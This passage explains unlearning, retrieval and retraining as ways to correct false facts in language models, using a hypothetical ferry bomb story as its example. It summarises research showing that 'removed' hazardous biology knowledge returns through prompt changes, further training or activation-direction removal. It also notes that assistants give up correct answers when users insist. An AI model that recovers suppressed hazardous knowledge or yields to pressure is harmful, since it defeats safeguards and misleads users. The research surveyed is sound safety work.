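
Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge without putting anything in its place. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the unwanted text less probable. A developer usually combines it with normal training on a "retain set" of text whose content the model should keep, so the quantity that training lowers is

−penalty(text to forget) + λ × penalty(text to retain)

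where λ sets how strongly to protect the rest. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) also tests negative preference optimization, a related approach, and representation misdirection, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject.

Knowledge removed from a model often comes back. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) examined two methods intended to remove hazardous knowledge. Simple changes to the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the supposedly removed material by up to 1,750 per cent, and further training on harmless text restored the knowledge. A developer's next routine update could therefore bring back the bomb story even if nobody is trying to recover it.

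*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers took a model that had undergone unlearning and removed certain directions from its internal activity without altering its weights. Its accuracy on a biology test rose to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning, so the knowledge was still in the weights. The researchers concluded that existing methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

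*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that unlearning methods that push the model away from the unwanted text generally hold up better when someone trains it on the same subject again, while methods that disrupt its internal representations hold up better under training on other subjects. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) recommends checks that would also suit a crisis report, such as questioning the model in another language and testing whether unlearning has damaged related knowledge.

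Damage to related knowledge is a particular problem when unlearning news. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* also describes models that learned to answer badly when harmless questions contained words from the unwanted text. The bomb story shares "ferry", "harbour" and the ship's name with every accurate report of the accident, so unlearning it could also worsen answers about the accident. Even perfect unlearning would not teach the model about the bow door. Unlearning makes more sense for a private person's name or a fabricated quotation, where the model doesn't need a replacement.

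### Supplying current sources at answer time

An assistant with web search can give the right answer without any change to its weights. It can use the investigators' report the day they publish it, and can also use any later revision.

Retrieval can give a model correct information. O'Brien and colleagues trained models without certain biology content, and those models could still use a passage that contained the answer. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots with web access debunked about three-quarters of recent false stories. But retrieval also causes errors when a search finds mainly false pages.

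Retrieved text does not always override what a model learned in training. A model gives up a claim more easily when the claim appears only in its prompt, so a user who insists there was a bomb might talk an assistant out of a correct answer it had just found. Models can also fail to apply a retrieved correction to related facts. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds that two older models readily repeated facts from the prompt but did much worse on questions that needed several steps, as they did with facts edited into their weights. Current assistants may do better because they can write out their reasoning.

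Each search also takes time and computing power, and the remedy works only when the assistant searches. If a user asks for a short story set aboard the *Maren Lund*, or a list of attacks at sea, the assistant may respond from its weights without searching. Anyone who runs an open model offline will also get answers from the weights alone.

### Does removal require full retraining?

Editing a model's weights or training it further can stop it from repeating a falsehood without full retraining, although the change may be narrow or make the model worse in other ways.

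The claim fits the evidence much better if removal means leaving no trace that later training or a clever prompt could bring back. Public tests have repeatedly recovered knowledge after unlearning, whereas the models that never trained on the filtered biology text still lacked most of that knowledge after further training on the subject. These results show that current unlearning methods fail, but they don't prove that every method that requires less compute must fail.

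Retraining alone isn't enough either. Retraining on the same corpus will teach the model the same falsehood again, so someone must first find and remove the copies, including translations and rewordings. If they miss one, the new model may still learn the claim.

A developer could retrain from a copy of the model saved before it trained on the first false document, but this saves little work if the training data was shuffled. If 20 such documents fall at random points in a run, the first comes on average 1/21 of the way through, so the developer would have to repeat about 95 per cent of the training. With only one such document, the developer would have to repeat half of the training on average.

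Complete removal may also be the wrong goal for most crisis reports. If early reports blamed a bomb but investigators found a faulty bow door, a model needs to retain both accounts to answer a user who has read the old story.

### What developers do, and who has to notice

Commercial developers disclose little about how they correct individual facts. Their known remedies are releasing new models with later cutoffs, giving assistants web search, and sometimes adding a notice about recent events to the assistant's standing instructions, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. None of these targets a specific false fact in the weights. The editing experiments by Meng, Shi and others used open models with at most 20 billion parameters, so they are also weak evidence of how well editing would work on the largest commercial models.

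Every targeted correction depends on somebody noticing the falsehood. The newspaper that first published the bomb story may know it was wrong, but it can't see what a model has learned from it. The developer can test the model but may never have heard of the ferry accident. Users usually ask about it because they don't know what happened. The person most likely to notice is someone the claim harms, such as a man whom an assistant wrongly names as an attacker. If the model is closed, only the developer can change its weights.

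Developers could look for errors without waiting for complaints. They could ask a model about each of the roughly 110,000 fact-checks published in a year, in five wordings and with search switched off. That would take 550,000 questions, a small job for an automated system. If the model believed 1 per cent of the claims, the developer would have 1,100 facts to correct. AlphaEdit has handled that many edits under lenient tests, but older methods became unusable after 1,000 edits in sequence in the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues. A batch of further training would probably be safer, with the linked facts tested before and after.

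Such a list would still leave out most ordinary errors, which no fact-checker covers. Developers could add newspapers' own published corrections if those were easy to collect. A story that a site deleted without explanation would appear on neither list, and the model could keep giving a bomb as the cause until someone who knew about the bow door happened to ask.
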